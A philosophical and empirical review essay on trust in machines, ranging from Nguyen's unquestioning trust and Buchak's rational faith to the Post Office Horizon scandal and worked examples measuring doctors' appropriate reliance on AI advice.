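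Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside the form Baier and Jones describe. He doesn't claim that objects can betray people in exactly the way that other people can, or that objects are open to moral criticism. Both forms of trust let people do more than they could alone, either by getting someone's cooperation or by making a thing part of their own activity. The two often occur together, as when someone stops questioning a friend because she is sure of the friend's good will. So Ryan could be right that nobody can have person-directed trust in a machine, and Nguyen could also be right that people trust machines in another way.

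### When it makes sense to stop checking

Nguyen defends the attitude mainly by arguing that people have limited attention and cannot question everything they depend on. A simple calculation shows when this is a good reason to stop checking. Suppose the driver's app chooses a bad route on 5% of trips, and each bad route adds 40 minutes. She can check a route against traffic reports, which takes 5 minutes and catches every error. If she never checks, errors add an average of 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes to each trip. If she always checks, she spends 5 minutes a trip. She therefore saves time on average by not checking, even though she knows that one route in twenty will be bad.

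Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate multiplied by the time lost to an error is greater than the time a check takes. For this driver, the break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. It falls as the stakes rise. If a bad route would make her miss a flight, which she counts as losing 400 minutes, she should check whenever the error rate is above 1.25%. If a check catches only half the errors, the break-even rate on an ordinary trip doubles to 25%.

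All this assumes that the driver knows the error rate. She usually discovers a bad route by sitting in traffic, but a chatbot's mistakes may go unnoticed, so a user who never checks may not learn how often it is wrong. Occasional checks are a remedy that adds little time. If the driver checks one trip in ten, the average time she loses per trip rises from 2 minutes to 2.3.

Game theorists have studied a similar policy. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) models pairs of players who meet repeatedly and can cooperate or exploit each other. A player using the Tit-for-Tat strategy copies the partner's last move, which requires observing every move. A player using a "trust-based" strategy checks only occasionally once the partner has passed a threshold. When checking appreciably lowers a player's payoff, the trust-based strategy can do better, especially in games of intermediate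 importance with many rounds. The paper suggests that people will behave this way even more with intelligent machines, which are likely to be harder to verify. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) finds that such strategies evolve in a wide range of social dilemmas. These results apply to a navigation app only by analogy, because the app, unlike the partners in these models, cannot be tempted to cheat.

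These arguments support a way of behaving, but trust, as Nguyen describes it, is an attitude. A driver could accept the calculation, stop checking the app, and still worry at every junction. She would be relying on the app without trusting it. If she trusted it, she could think about something else, but she might be slower to notice if the app got worse.

### Whether this is only a habit

Someone who has unthinkingly followed the same app for years may seem to have a habit rather than trust. Nguyen can answer that trust involves resistance to questions. A walker who gives no thought to her footing on an ordinary hiking path, but starts looking down at the first bump, neither trusts nor distrusts the path. Likewise, a driver who follows her app out of habit may readily agree, when her passenger asks, that they should check other routes. She has the habit but does not trust the app, though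 nobody could tell this from watching her drive alone.

A harder problem is that not questioning something doesn't seem enough to explain how trust feels. *Contextual Trust* (2023) makes this objection and notes that Nguyen replies to it elsewhere in his paper. His reply is presumably that people build trusted things into their own activity, but his definition doesn't mention this. Few people question whether a bookshelf will hold, so most people trust it by his definition, yet Nguyen says its collapse leaves him only annoyed, not betrayed. Either his definition is too broad, or trust doesn't always carry the possibility of betrayal.

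Nguyen also uses the way people talk as evidence. Such evidence cannot settle whether objects are appropriate targets of trust, as Hatherley argues in *Data over dialogue* (2025) against critics who had pointed to talk of trusting bridges, cars and institutions. Nguyen anticipates this objection. Even if talk of trusting the ground is a metaphor, he thinks there must be a reason people use it after an earthquake, and he cares more about the attitude than about its name.

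### Viehoff's comparison

Viehoff treats what people call "trust" as a choice, and asks which concept of trust would serve them best. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate, account for how they feel when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff concludes that neither the narrow concept, which applies only to agents, nor a wider one like Nguyen's would clearly be better, as long as everyone understood which one they were using.

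Nguyen's account and the narrow concept of trust each have trouble with cases that the other handles well. Kant's neighbours are Baier's example of mere reliance, but on Nguyen's account they trust him as soon as they stop thinking about whether he will appear. The narrow concept doesn't distinguish someone who occasionally uses a device from someone who has built it into everything she does.

Viehoff also thinks the narrow view overstates the role of betrayal. A teacher who trusted a student to attend a video appointment may be only slightly annoyed when the student misses it, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something stronger than disappointment. Viehoff suggests that all failures of trust involve surprise, a sudden reversal of what someone reasonably expected. This seems too weak, because a person who merely predicted a dry afternoon can also be surprised by rain.

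Ryan worries that people may talk of trusting AI while keeping assumptions about responsibility that suit only people. Viehoff replies that people willing to rate an AI's trustworthiness are no more likely to hold it fully responsible, and that being able to distrust technology may be worth some confusion. Publicly distrusting a system could also press its designers to improve it. Viehoff admits that this partly depends on effects that are hard to predict, and leans towards Nickel's later account, which lies between the two. On that account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something important and expects it to do its job, but she blames its designers if it fails.

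### Technologies that invite trust

Nguyen himself warns that the unquestioning attitude leaves people exposed. He compares it to a country opening its borders, which increases both efficiency and vulnerability. Google can change how it ranks search results without users noticing, and people who let those results guide their attention will then focus on different things without choosing to. A fitness tracker's daily scores may change a person's reasons for exercising. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they make each new device part of their lives without thinking about such effects.

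Chatbots make this mistake easier to make. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) says their fluent, confident prose reads as trustworthy whether or not it is. Kubsch cites one check in which a frontier model made up 44.5% of its references when drafting research proposals without grounding in the literature. In another, physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe. The low end of that range matches the error rate of the driver's app, but an unsafe medical answer can do far more harm than a loss of 40 minutes, so a patient may need to check the chatbot's answers even though the driver doesn't need to check the app.

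Chatbots often make their answers harder to check than they need to be. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed recorded conversations with several chatbots up to October 2025. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a reply to it, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address.

This shows that an unquestioning attitude can be easy to form without being justified. It does not show that people cannot trust machines, since a con man's victims really do trust him.

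### Whether trust leaves room for vigilance

If trusting something means not questioning it, trust seems to rule out monitoring. Philosophers have the same worry about trust between people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* asks whether someone who monitors another person past a certain point really trusts them. Viehoff mentions cases from the philosopher Gordon in which people seem to trust someone while checking on them. If these are cases of trust, then not every form of trust requires an unquestioning attitude, and Nguyen could accept that.

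*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") adopts Nguyen's account for AI and argues that users should also be vigilant. The idea comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), which claims that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. In *Caveat Usor*, vigilance is a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. Users can trust a system while being ready to respond to such signs, but not while actively searching for them. A driver who never checks traffic reports is still vigilant in this sense if she heeds a closure sign.

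This works only if errors come with signs that users can recognise, and a chatbot's false answer may look just like a true one. Kubsch offers a partial solution. Readers automatically compare new claims with what they already know, and a vigilant reader acts on any mismatch, however confident the claim sounds. She can do this without looking for errors, but only if she knows enough about the subject to notice them. Kubsch acknowledges that researchers have not yet tested this kind of vigilance directly, especially in cases where an AI is confidently wrong.

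Kubsch recommends scrutinizing a claim in proportion to how likely it is to be wrong. The driver could apply this to her app. Suppose five in six of her trips are in town, where the app is wrong 2% of the time, and the rest are in the hills, where it is wrong 20% of the time. The overall error rate is still 5%, so she loses an average of 2 minutes a trip if she never checks and 5 if she always does. If she checks only in the hills, she loses 1.5. She does best by trusting the app in town and questioning it in the hills, which Nguyen's account allows because trust can be limited to particular tasks.

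People may not be able to adjust their trust deliberately. Levy, in *In trust we trust*, discusses hoax articles sent to journals and a faked identity on social media, and argues that people cannot intentionally reduce how much they trust in such contexts. If chatbots are similar, telling users to be more vigilant may do little. Still, Biswas and Lin found that 28.7% of users' replies to a checkable claim or recommendation asked for support or disputed the answer. Some of the other users may have checked the answer elsewhere, so the figure doesn't show how many had an unquestioning attitude.

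### Healthy distrust

A person may also have reason to distrust a system that works well. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* gives the example of a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' illnesses and raises their premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer can reasonably distrust it because the insurer would profit from overestimating her risk, whether or not it does so. The article calls this healthy distrust, a wary stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards an organisation's use of AI in a particular setting.

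The article draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people decide to take, and dangers, which come from outside. The insurer takes a risk by using the system, while its customers face a danger. Luhmann thinks only people who take risks can trust, so it makes little sense to ask the customers to trust the system.

Healthy distrust is compatible with Nguyen's kind of trust, because the two can concern different things. The customer might accept without question that the system predicts illness accurately and still object to what the insurer does with the prediction. The article says that people can trust and distrust the same system at once, for example by trusting it with the tasks it was trained for and distrusting it with others.

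One objection is that such distrust will delay useful systems. The article replies that the delay is often worth it, given the record of discrimination and surveillance involving AI. It also accepts that healthy distrust has to rest on trust in something else. A doctor can doubt an AI's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience of the disease, but many people whom AI affects have no comparable knowledge. Others, such as employees or people applying for welfare, may have to go along with results they distrust. The article says that protecting them may take regulation or changes to institutions.

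## The view that what people have in algorithms is faith

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience has not checked that experience either. However much people investigate, they end up acting on something they haven't verified. Some sociologists think a kind of faith allows people to act without that verification.

### The leap in trust

Georg Simmel, writing at the start of the twentieth century, placed trust between knowledge and ignorance. Trusting a person is unnecessary if we know everything about him and has no sensible basis if we know nothing. Simmel regarded a farmer's confidence that his field will bear grain as a weak form of inductive knowledge. He thought that trust in a person also contains something beyond incomplete knowledge. He found this element hard to describe and thought it was clearest in religious faith, since believing in God doesn't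 mean having a moderate amount of evidence about him.

Simmel's farmer makes it harder to extend his view to algorithms, because a driver's confidence in her navigation app looks much like the farmer's confidence in his field. In 1990 Anthony Giddens gave a reason for treating technology differently. He wrote about "expert systems", the bodies of technical knowledge behind houses, roads, aircraft and much else. A person going upstairs at home knows almost nothing about how the architect and the builder made sure that the floor would hold. Giddens thought her confidence expressed faith in the correctness of principles she does not know. Similarly, the driver does not know how her app combines satellite signals, traffic data and a map. Giddens also noticed that people renew this faith when they meet a system's representatives, such as a calm cabin crew, but a driver using a navigation app meets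 no such representatives.

Guido Möllering, who studies organisations, calls the further element a leap of faith and puts it at the centre of trust. He finds that earlier research explains trust as a rational choice, a routine, or something people build up gradually by trusting. He thinks trust draws on all three, but that none removes the chance of harm. People who trust suspend their uncertainty and act as if things had already turned out well. In *Trust on the Line*, Keymolen (2016) builds on his account and asks why people who have read about state surveillance of the internet still look for the green icon in their browser and send money. She answers that trusting means acting as if one were sure while knowing that one never will be.

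None of this yet shows that the driver has faith in Faulkner's sense, because the leap covers missing evidence, whereas Faulkner's faith survives contrary evidence. A driver can take the back road without enough evidence and still turn round at the closure sign. Keymolen's example comes closer, since the internet users in it know of reasons for caution, but reports of surveillance are evidence that someone may be watching a payment, not that the payment will go astray. And if all trust includes a leap, then so does the driver's trust in her cousin, and the leap is not specific to algorithms. To show that people's attitude to algorithms is closer to faith, one would have to show that the gap in the evidence is unusually wide, or that people keep trusting algorithms despite evidence against doing so.

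### Leaps of faith and talk of magic

In *A Leap of Faith*, Braun, Bleher and Hummel (2021) argue that both the supporters and the critics of "trustworthy AI" misunderstand trust. They think people grant trust through leaps of faith, so it remains fragile and no formula can reliably produce it. They also see value in distrust, which lets people do without a technology, limit its power and keep meaningful control over it.

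This seems right about formulas. A hospital could meet every requirement in the European Commission's guidelines and still find that its patients refuse the system. The guidelines would still be useful, because a system can be trustworthy whether or not anyone trusts it. But the fragile trust that Braun and colleagues describe is almost the opposite of what Faulkner means by faith. The mother in his example can keep her faith in her son through repeated thefts, whereas this trust may begin with a leap but can collapse as soon as something goes wrong.

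A better reason to think that AI widens the gap starts from Max Weber's account of modern life. Weber said that the modern world is disenchanted, meaning that people no longer believe in mysterious forces and assume that one could, in principle, master everything by calculation. A tram passenger may not know how the tram works, but she assumes that somebody does, and the same goes for Giddens's staircase. Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, argue that deep learning, which finds layered patterns in large amounts of data, upsets this assumption. Such systems predict well, but specialists cannot fully explain why. A face-recognition system may work without using eyes, noses or mouths. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the success of deep learning "a kind of magic", and François Chollet, then at Google, likened researchers' ad hoc adjustments of their algorithms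 to "folklore and magic spells".

Campolo and Crawford call this way of talking enchanted determinism. It presents deep learning as beyond present science, yet able to detect the truth about people's identities, emotions and characters. Unlike marketing hype, which covers up a technology's failures, enchanted determinism thrives when systems succeed, at least by their makers' own measures. One of Campolo and Crawford's cases is the attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Their main complaint is political. They argue that talk of magic shields makers from responsibility while the makers' systems classify people who have no say in it. Thomasen and Kellen (2025) make the same criticism in *Smoke & Mirrors* and stress that such talk can be a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility.

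However, calling a network magical does not show that a researcher has faith in it, since the same researcher may test it every week. People can also have evidence that something works without knowing how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, because they had seen that it did. A deep learning system's test results are evidence of the same kind. Talk of magic does more harm when it encourages people to extend their confidence from what a system has done to what nobody has tested, for example from recognising a face to judging a person's character from it. Their acceptance then goes beyond the evidence. If they also want a machine that can judge character to exist, and dismiss its mistakes, they are close to having faith in it.

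### When faith is rational

In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, Buchak (2012) argues that faith can be sensible, and that it has more to do with how people act than with how firmly they believe. For her, a person has faith that a claim is true if she takes a risk on it and prefers to commit to doing so before looking at any further evidence. Taking a risk on a claim means choosing an act that is better than the alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false.

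Buchak imagines Ann and Erin, who have the same evidence about whether Dan can keep a secret. Both put the probability at 0.9 and have the same amount to lose. Ann tells Dan her secret. Erin asks a third person about Dan, gets a reassuring answer, and then tells him hers. Only Ann shows faith, although both told Dan and were equally confident at the start. Faith also depends on what is at stake. Someone may have faith that her car will start when she is going to work, but check the engine when she has to carry an organ to a hospital.

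Buchak rejects the idea that having faith means acting as if one were certain. Anyone who did that would bet a million dollars to win a penny. Möllering's "as if" has the same problem if taken literally. The driver who acts as if the road were open would have to stake anything on it, and nobody who uses a navigation app would do that.

Buchak uses a simple decision to work out when faith is rational. With her illustrative values, telling Dan the secret is worth 10 to Ann if he keeps it and 0 if he doesn't, while saying nothing is worth 1 either way. Ann's probability that he will keep it is 0.9, which gives telling him an expected value of 9. She should tell him unless that probability falls below 0.1. For that to happen, the odds would have to go from 9 to 1 in Dan's favour to worse than 9 to 1 against, which would take evidence more than 81 times as likely if he is a gossip as if he is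 discreet, and a casual remark from an acquaintance is not that strong.

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that if evidence is free and might change one's decision, looking at it before deciding has a higher expected value than not looking. If it could not change the decision, looking makes no difference. Ann therefore loses nothing by not asking around, and if asking has any drawback, such as a delay when Dan is leaving tonight, she does better to tell him at once. Buchak thinks faith is most likely to be rational when delay is harmful, when the person is already confident, and when any evidence against the claim would be inconclusive and so might mislead her. The person's confidence must still fit her evidence. Someone whose friend has leaked every secret so far can have faith that he will keep the next one, but Buchak calls this faith misplaced.

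She also considers whether checking up on people might harm a relationship, as when a husband hires a private investigator, and concludes only tentatively that this could make faith rational. Checking up on an algorithm, as when the driver looks at the traffic reports, carries no such risk, so only the drawbacks of delay can justify faith in the app.

In *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence*, Buchak (2017) extends the account to what people do after contrary evidence arrives, arguing that faith keeps them committed to long and risky projects they might otherwise abandon. Commitment can help even a driver, since switching between the motorway and the hills at every piece of bad news may take longer than sticking to either. But whether she should stay committed depends on how bad the news is and who suffers if she is wrong.

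### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office installed accounting software called Horizon in its British branches around the end of the 1990s. Subpostmasters, who run most of the branches on contract, were held responsible for any missing money. When Horizon showed that a branch held less cash than it should, the Post Office accepted the figure, demanded the difference and often prosecuted. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been 90 convictions in the previous eleven years.

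That increase was itself evidence. Either the software had exposed dishonesty that earlier accounting had missed, or many subpostmasters had turned to crime at about the same time, or the software was wrong. The Post Office also had more direct evidence. In a civil dispute over a branch at Cleveleys, Lancashire, in the early 2000s, a computer expert found fault with Horizon, and the Post Office settled. In 2011 and 2012 it discovered defects that had affected 76 branches. In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office that an engineer from Fujitsu, the supplier, had given evidence for the prosecution without disclosing bugs he knew about.

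The Post Office kept defending Horizon in court until 2019. That year, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, *Bates & Others v Post Office Ltd* established that the system had defects that could make money appear to be missing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had known there were serious questions about Horizon's reliability. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed far more convictions.

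The law made this easier. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a peer describes the older rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial had to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected its output. The Law Commission recommended repeal. Since 2000, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. GRIP describes a 1995 letter in which the Post Office told the Law Commission that it would find it difficult to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate.

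Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, points out that a presumption is only a starting point, which evidence can displace, and that courts could not manage without presumptions. They presume that a contract is genuine, for example, until someone shows that it is a fake. But a person accused of forging a contract can usually see the contract. In a Horizon trial, the prosecution pointed to a shortfall in the accounts and did not have to prove that the software worked. A subpostmaster who had taken nothing had to find evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. People could then take each conviction as further proof that the figures were right. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes the general point that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption that software works is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining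 access to justice in a digital age* adds the obstacles of high costs, reluctance to disclose documents, and a lack of technical knowledge among judges as well as defendants.

Parallel Parliament records that successive ministers resisted reform because almost all criminal cases now involve computer evidence, so a change could delay trials and hamper prosecutors. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the question in January 2025. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated a clause, proposed by Baroness Chakrabarti, that would have abolished the presumption and told courts to make rules for testing computer evidence. The government preferred to act through procedural rules alone. According to Parallel Parliament, one peer said this would leave an "absurdity" in place, and Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix". She asked how defendants could make their case without access to the system,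 and thought the presumption even less defensible now that AI can produce plausible falsehoods. By May the bill had become the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). Under the plan the peers described, defendants may get better procedures for challenging computer evidence, but the presumption survives.

### Whether the Post Office had faith in Horizon

From the outside, this looks like faith. For well over a decade, and against mounting evidence, the Post Office claimed that Horizon was reliable. Lord Beamish told the Lords that it had spent more than £100 million of public money defending that claim, and that it was now opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program. But persistence is only one of Faulkner's three conditions for faith, which also require that the person accepts the claim and wants it to be true.

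Whether the Post Office accepted the claim depends on which people we mean. An investigator who had never heard of a bug simply had a false belief. A lawyer who had read Clarke's advice, concluded that past evidence was unsafe and still assured a court that all was well would have been deceiving the court, and could not have had faith in a claim they did not believe. The people most likely to have had faith are the managers between these two cases, who heard complaint after complaint and dismissed each one as a thief's excuse.

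It is harder to say whether these managers wanted Horizon to be reliable or only had an interest in defending it. The 1995 letter, which predates the Horizon prosecutions, shows such an interest, and the Post Office later also had money, past convictions and its reputation to protect. Someone who wants to avoid a scandal can get what she wants even if the software is inaccurate, as long as nobody can prove a fault, but someone who wants it to be accurate cannot. Both would make the same public statements, but they would probably behave differently if offered a private test of the system. The person who wants accuracy would have a reason to run the test, so that engineers could fix any faults, while the person who wants to avoid a scandal might prefer not to know the result.

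The Court of Appeal found serious failures to investigate and to disclose, which suggests the second. But this isn't decisive, because refusing to look can also be a sign of faith. In Buchak's example, a husband who has faith in his wife doesn't open an envelope that would show him whether she has been unfaithful.

Buchak's requirement of risk is more useful here. An official who wanted a conviction only if the figures were right was taking a risk on them. But an official who would rather convict an innocent subpostmaster than see Horizon discredited preferred to prosecute whether or not the figures were right, so he took no risk on them and the subpostmaster bore it instead. By Buchak's definition, that official had no faith in Horizon, however strongly he defended it.

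An official of the better sort could have had faith, but it would have been irrational. With one of Ann's figures changed, suppose that a sound prosecution is worth 10, dropping the case is worth 1, and convicting an innocent person is worth −50. If the probability that the account figures are right is 0.9, prosecuting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is still better than dropping the case. Suppose also that an engineer can examine the records first and will find any fault, but the delay reduces the value of a sound prosecution by 0.5. The expected value rises to 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.65. Prosecuting at once would be better only if the delay removed more than half the value of a sound prosecution. The numbers are invented, but a missing sum in a branch account did not require anyone to act that quickly.

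Some people at the Post Office may well have had faith in Horizon, but the institution's conduct does not establish this, because an organisation protecting itself would have done much the same. The courts are an even weaker example of faith, because a judge who applies a presumption is following a rule and need not care whether the software works.

### Deference without faith

Many people who go along with an algorithm are more like the subpostmasters than the Post Office. Subpostmasters made up shortfalls out of their savings, and some pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a charge of theft. They acted on Horizon's figures because they had no power to do anything else, and it would be absurd to say they had faith in those figures. Other people lack expertise or time, like a juror who accepts a printout because she cannot judge software, or a driver who follows her app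 because her flight leaves in an hour. All of these people can act on a machine's output without wanting it to be right for its own sake or being inclined to resist evidence that it is wrong.

Defenders of the faith view can answer that faith may lie in the act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Daniel Speak's in which Thomas, whose upbringing left him deeply distrustful of the police, has to jump from a dangerous spot so that an officer can catch him. He has evidence that the officer is reliable, but he cannot shake off his distrust. He jumps anyway, and it seems natural to say that he put his faith in the officer. But if the jump is enough, then the man running from his enemies also has faith in the branch over the chasm, when he is merely relying on it and thinks it may well break. Thomas's case is probably more persuasive because he has good evidence and acts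 on it despite his distrust.

Buchak's account has a similar difficulty with the hurried driver. If she would rather set off than spend time on the traffic reports, she counts as having faith in the route, though she might say only that she was late. Buchak recognises that a stricter standard could require a person with faith to turn down evidence even when getting it takes no time or effort. She thinks people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes can sometimes do this rationally, because evidence may mislead them. On this standard, the driver has faith only if she would ignore a traffic report already on her screen, and most drivers would glance at it.

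The Post Office cannot claim that it lacked time, power or expertise, since it could have asked Fujitsu's engineers at any point. The subpostmasters could not ask them. When outside funding let them pay for lawyers and computer experts, 555 claimants took the Post Office to court, which shows that their earlier compliance had little to do with faith.

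## The view that only appropriate reliance matters

Because the Post Office acted on wrong figures, the subpostmasters lost their savings, whether the managers who pursued them had faith in Horizon or were only protecting the organisation. Many engineers and experimental psychologists take a similar view of AI. They worry less about what to call people's attitude to a system than about appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

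Researchers disagree about whether trust is still worth studying. Lee and See think the way to achieve appropriate reliance is to make people's trust appropriate. According to the University of Zurich's *Paper accepted at AlpCHI'26*, Patricia Kahr and Abraham Bernstein's *Enough With Trust!* criticises researchers for measuring trust by default and proposes studying what responsible collaboration between people and AI requires.

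### Matching trust to what a system can do

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. Overtrust can lead to misuse. In one of their examples, pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

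In Lee and See's terms, trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also require resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when a system's capability changes, and specificity, which is how closely trust follows particular functions, moments and situations. For example, the driver's navigation app was wrong more often in the hills than in town. If she trusts it everywhere to the degree that its overall accuracy justifies, her trust is well calibrated on average but not specific enough, and she will follow the app too readily in the hills.

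A general tendency to trust machines doesn't seem to cause misuse. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment on attitudes to automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with a high tendency to trust it detected 53.4% of its failures, while people with a low tendency detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular system, though they say this needs more research.

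Like Lee and See, Everett and colleagues distinguish trust from the behaviour it may lead to, and they separate both from trustworthiness. In the standard psychological model, a system's actual trustworthiness leads people to perceive it as trustworthy, which leads them to trust it and then to act on that trust. Any of these links can fail, as when a reliable system looks unreliable. Everett and colleagues conclude that engineers can build a system that deserves trust but cannot program people to trust it, and that engineers should aim for the first.

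Researchers often blur these distinctions when they measure trust. Some questionnaires ask people whether they trust a system and also whether it is reliable, which is a question about perceived trustworthiness. Other researchers use an economic game in which one player sends money to a partner, who decides how much to return. They have used an AI as the partner, although Everett and colleagues point out that an AI is unlikely to value money as people do.

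### A hundred scans

A numerical example shows why the distinction between attitude and behaviour matters. Suppose two doctors, Maya and Tom, each examine the same 100 scans for signs of a disease. For each scan, they make their own judgement, see an AI's answer, and then give a final answer. Later tests establish whether the disease was present. Maya and Tom make the same initial judgements but respond differently to the AI.

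| Who is right at first | Scans | Never follow the AI | Always follow it | Choose perfectly | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Final answers that are right** | **100** | **70** | **80** | **90** | **83** | **73** |

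A doctor who ignored the AI would get 70 scans right, and one who always followed it would get 80. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 90, the most anyone can get by choosing between them, because the doctor and the AI give the same wrong answer on the other 10.

Maya follows the AI on 15 of the 20 scans where only the AI is right, and on 2 of the 10 where only she is right. Those 2 are cases of overreliance, because she gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. The 5 scans where she keeps her own wrong answer are cases of underreliance. She does better than she or the AI would alone.

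Researchers often turn such counts into two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of times a person correctly switches to the AI's answer, divided by the number of cases in which only the AI was right at first. Maya's is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times a person correctly keeps her own answer, divided by the number of cases in which only she was right at first. Maya's is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%.

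Tom's ratios are 50% and 30%. Both leave out the scans on which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from such cases, since the doctor would have given the same answer without the AI.

Maya and Tom could give the same answer to a questionnaire about how much they trust the AI. Each follows it on 17 of the 30 scans where they initially disagree with it, and so gives its answer on 87 of the 100 scans. Yet Maya gets ten more scans right. If a manager told them both to follow the AI every time, Tom would gain 7 right answers and Maya would lose 3. So the manager can't work out what advice to give from a trust score or a rate of agreement. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people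 follow it two-thirds of the time, they may be right anywhere from a third of the time to all of the time.

Trust scores are still somewhat useful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was moderate (0.425), so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the system. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes studies by Shaw and Nave in which people who trusted AI more were substantially more likely to follow its wrong advice. Attitudes therefore affect how often people follow a system. But Tom needs to follow it on different scans, and a trust score doesn't measure which scans he follows it on.

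### How studies measure trust and reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately and found three ways of measuring this, which give different results even for the same person. Ten studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the AI's advice and the final answer. Under this view, Maya would have 12 cases of overreliance, because the count includes the 10 scans on which she and the AI made the same mistake. Another ten studies use the two ratios, under which she would have 2. The remaining two measure how much the AI influences people and whether for better or worse. The AI improved 15 of Maya's answers and made 2 worse.

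The most common measure, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen measured overreliance but only 8 measured underreliance, so researchers seem to worry more about people believing a machine too readily than about people ignoring good advice. Twenty studies also asked participants for their impressions. Eight asked how confident they were in their decisions, 5 used a standard questionnaire on trust in automation, and 4 asked about perceived trust in some other way. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Someone may trust a system just because it tends to agree with them.

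Raees and Papangelis included only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so their figures don't show how often other researchers use only a trust score. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments intended to measure trust. One used a questionnaire, and the other counted how often people followed the machine. Scharowski and colleagues think only the first measured trust and the second measured reliance. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

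Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, find the same confusion in research on programming. Some articles, including several with authors employed by companies that benefit from wider adoption of the tools, treat a programmer's acceptance of AI-generated code as trust in the AI. But a programmer may accept code because of a deadline, and accepting it does not show that it was good. Maya and Tom would both have an acceptance rate of 87%.

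### Following more often and choosing better

If only appropriate reliance matters, the practical problem is how to make people more like Maya. Giving them more information may not do this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the technical specifications alone, an explanation, or all of these.

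The AI's advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. Participants were right in 61.8% to 66.9% of cases, depending on what they saw, so all four groups would have done better by always following the AI. They had some ability to spot errors, since they rejected about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice. But because right advice was more common, more than two-thirds of their rejections were mistakes.

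The separate verdicts made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. People followed correct advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Explanations also led people to follow correct advice more often, without clearly changing how often they rejected wrong advice. Explanations raised accuracy because the AI was usually right, and people showed no sign of having become better at telling when it was wrong.

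Participants seem to have taken agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the AI was right. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Agreement may well be a useful sign outside the experiment, so this part of the result doesn't show that people reason badly about AI in general.

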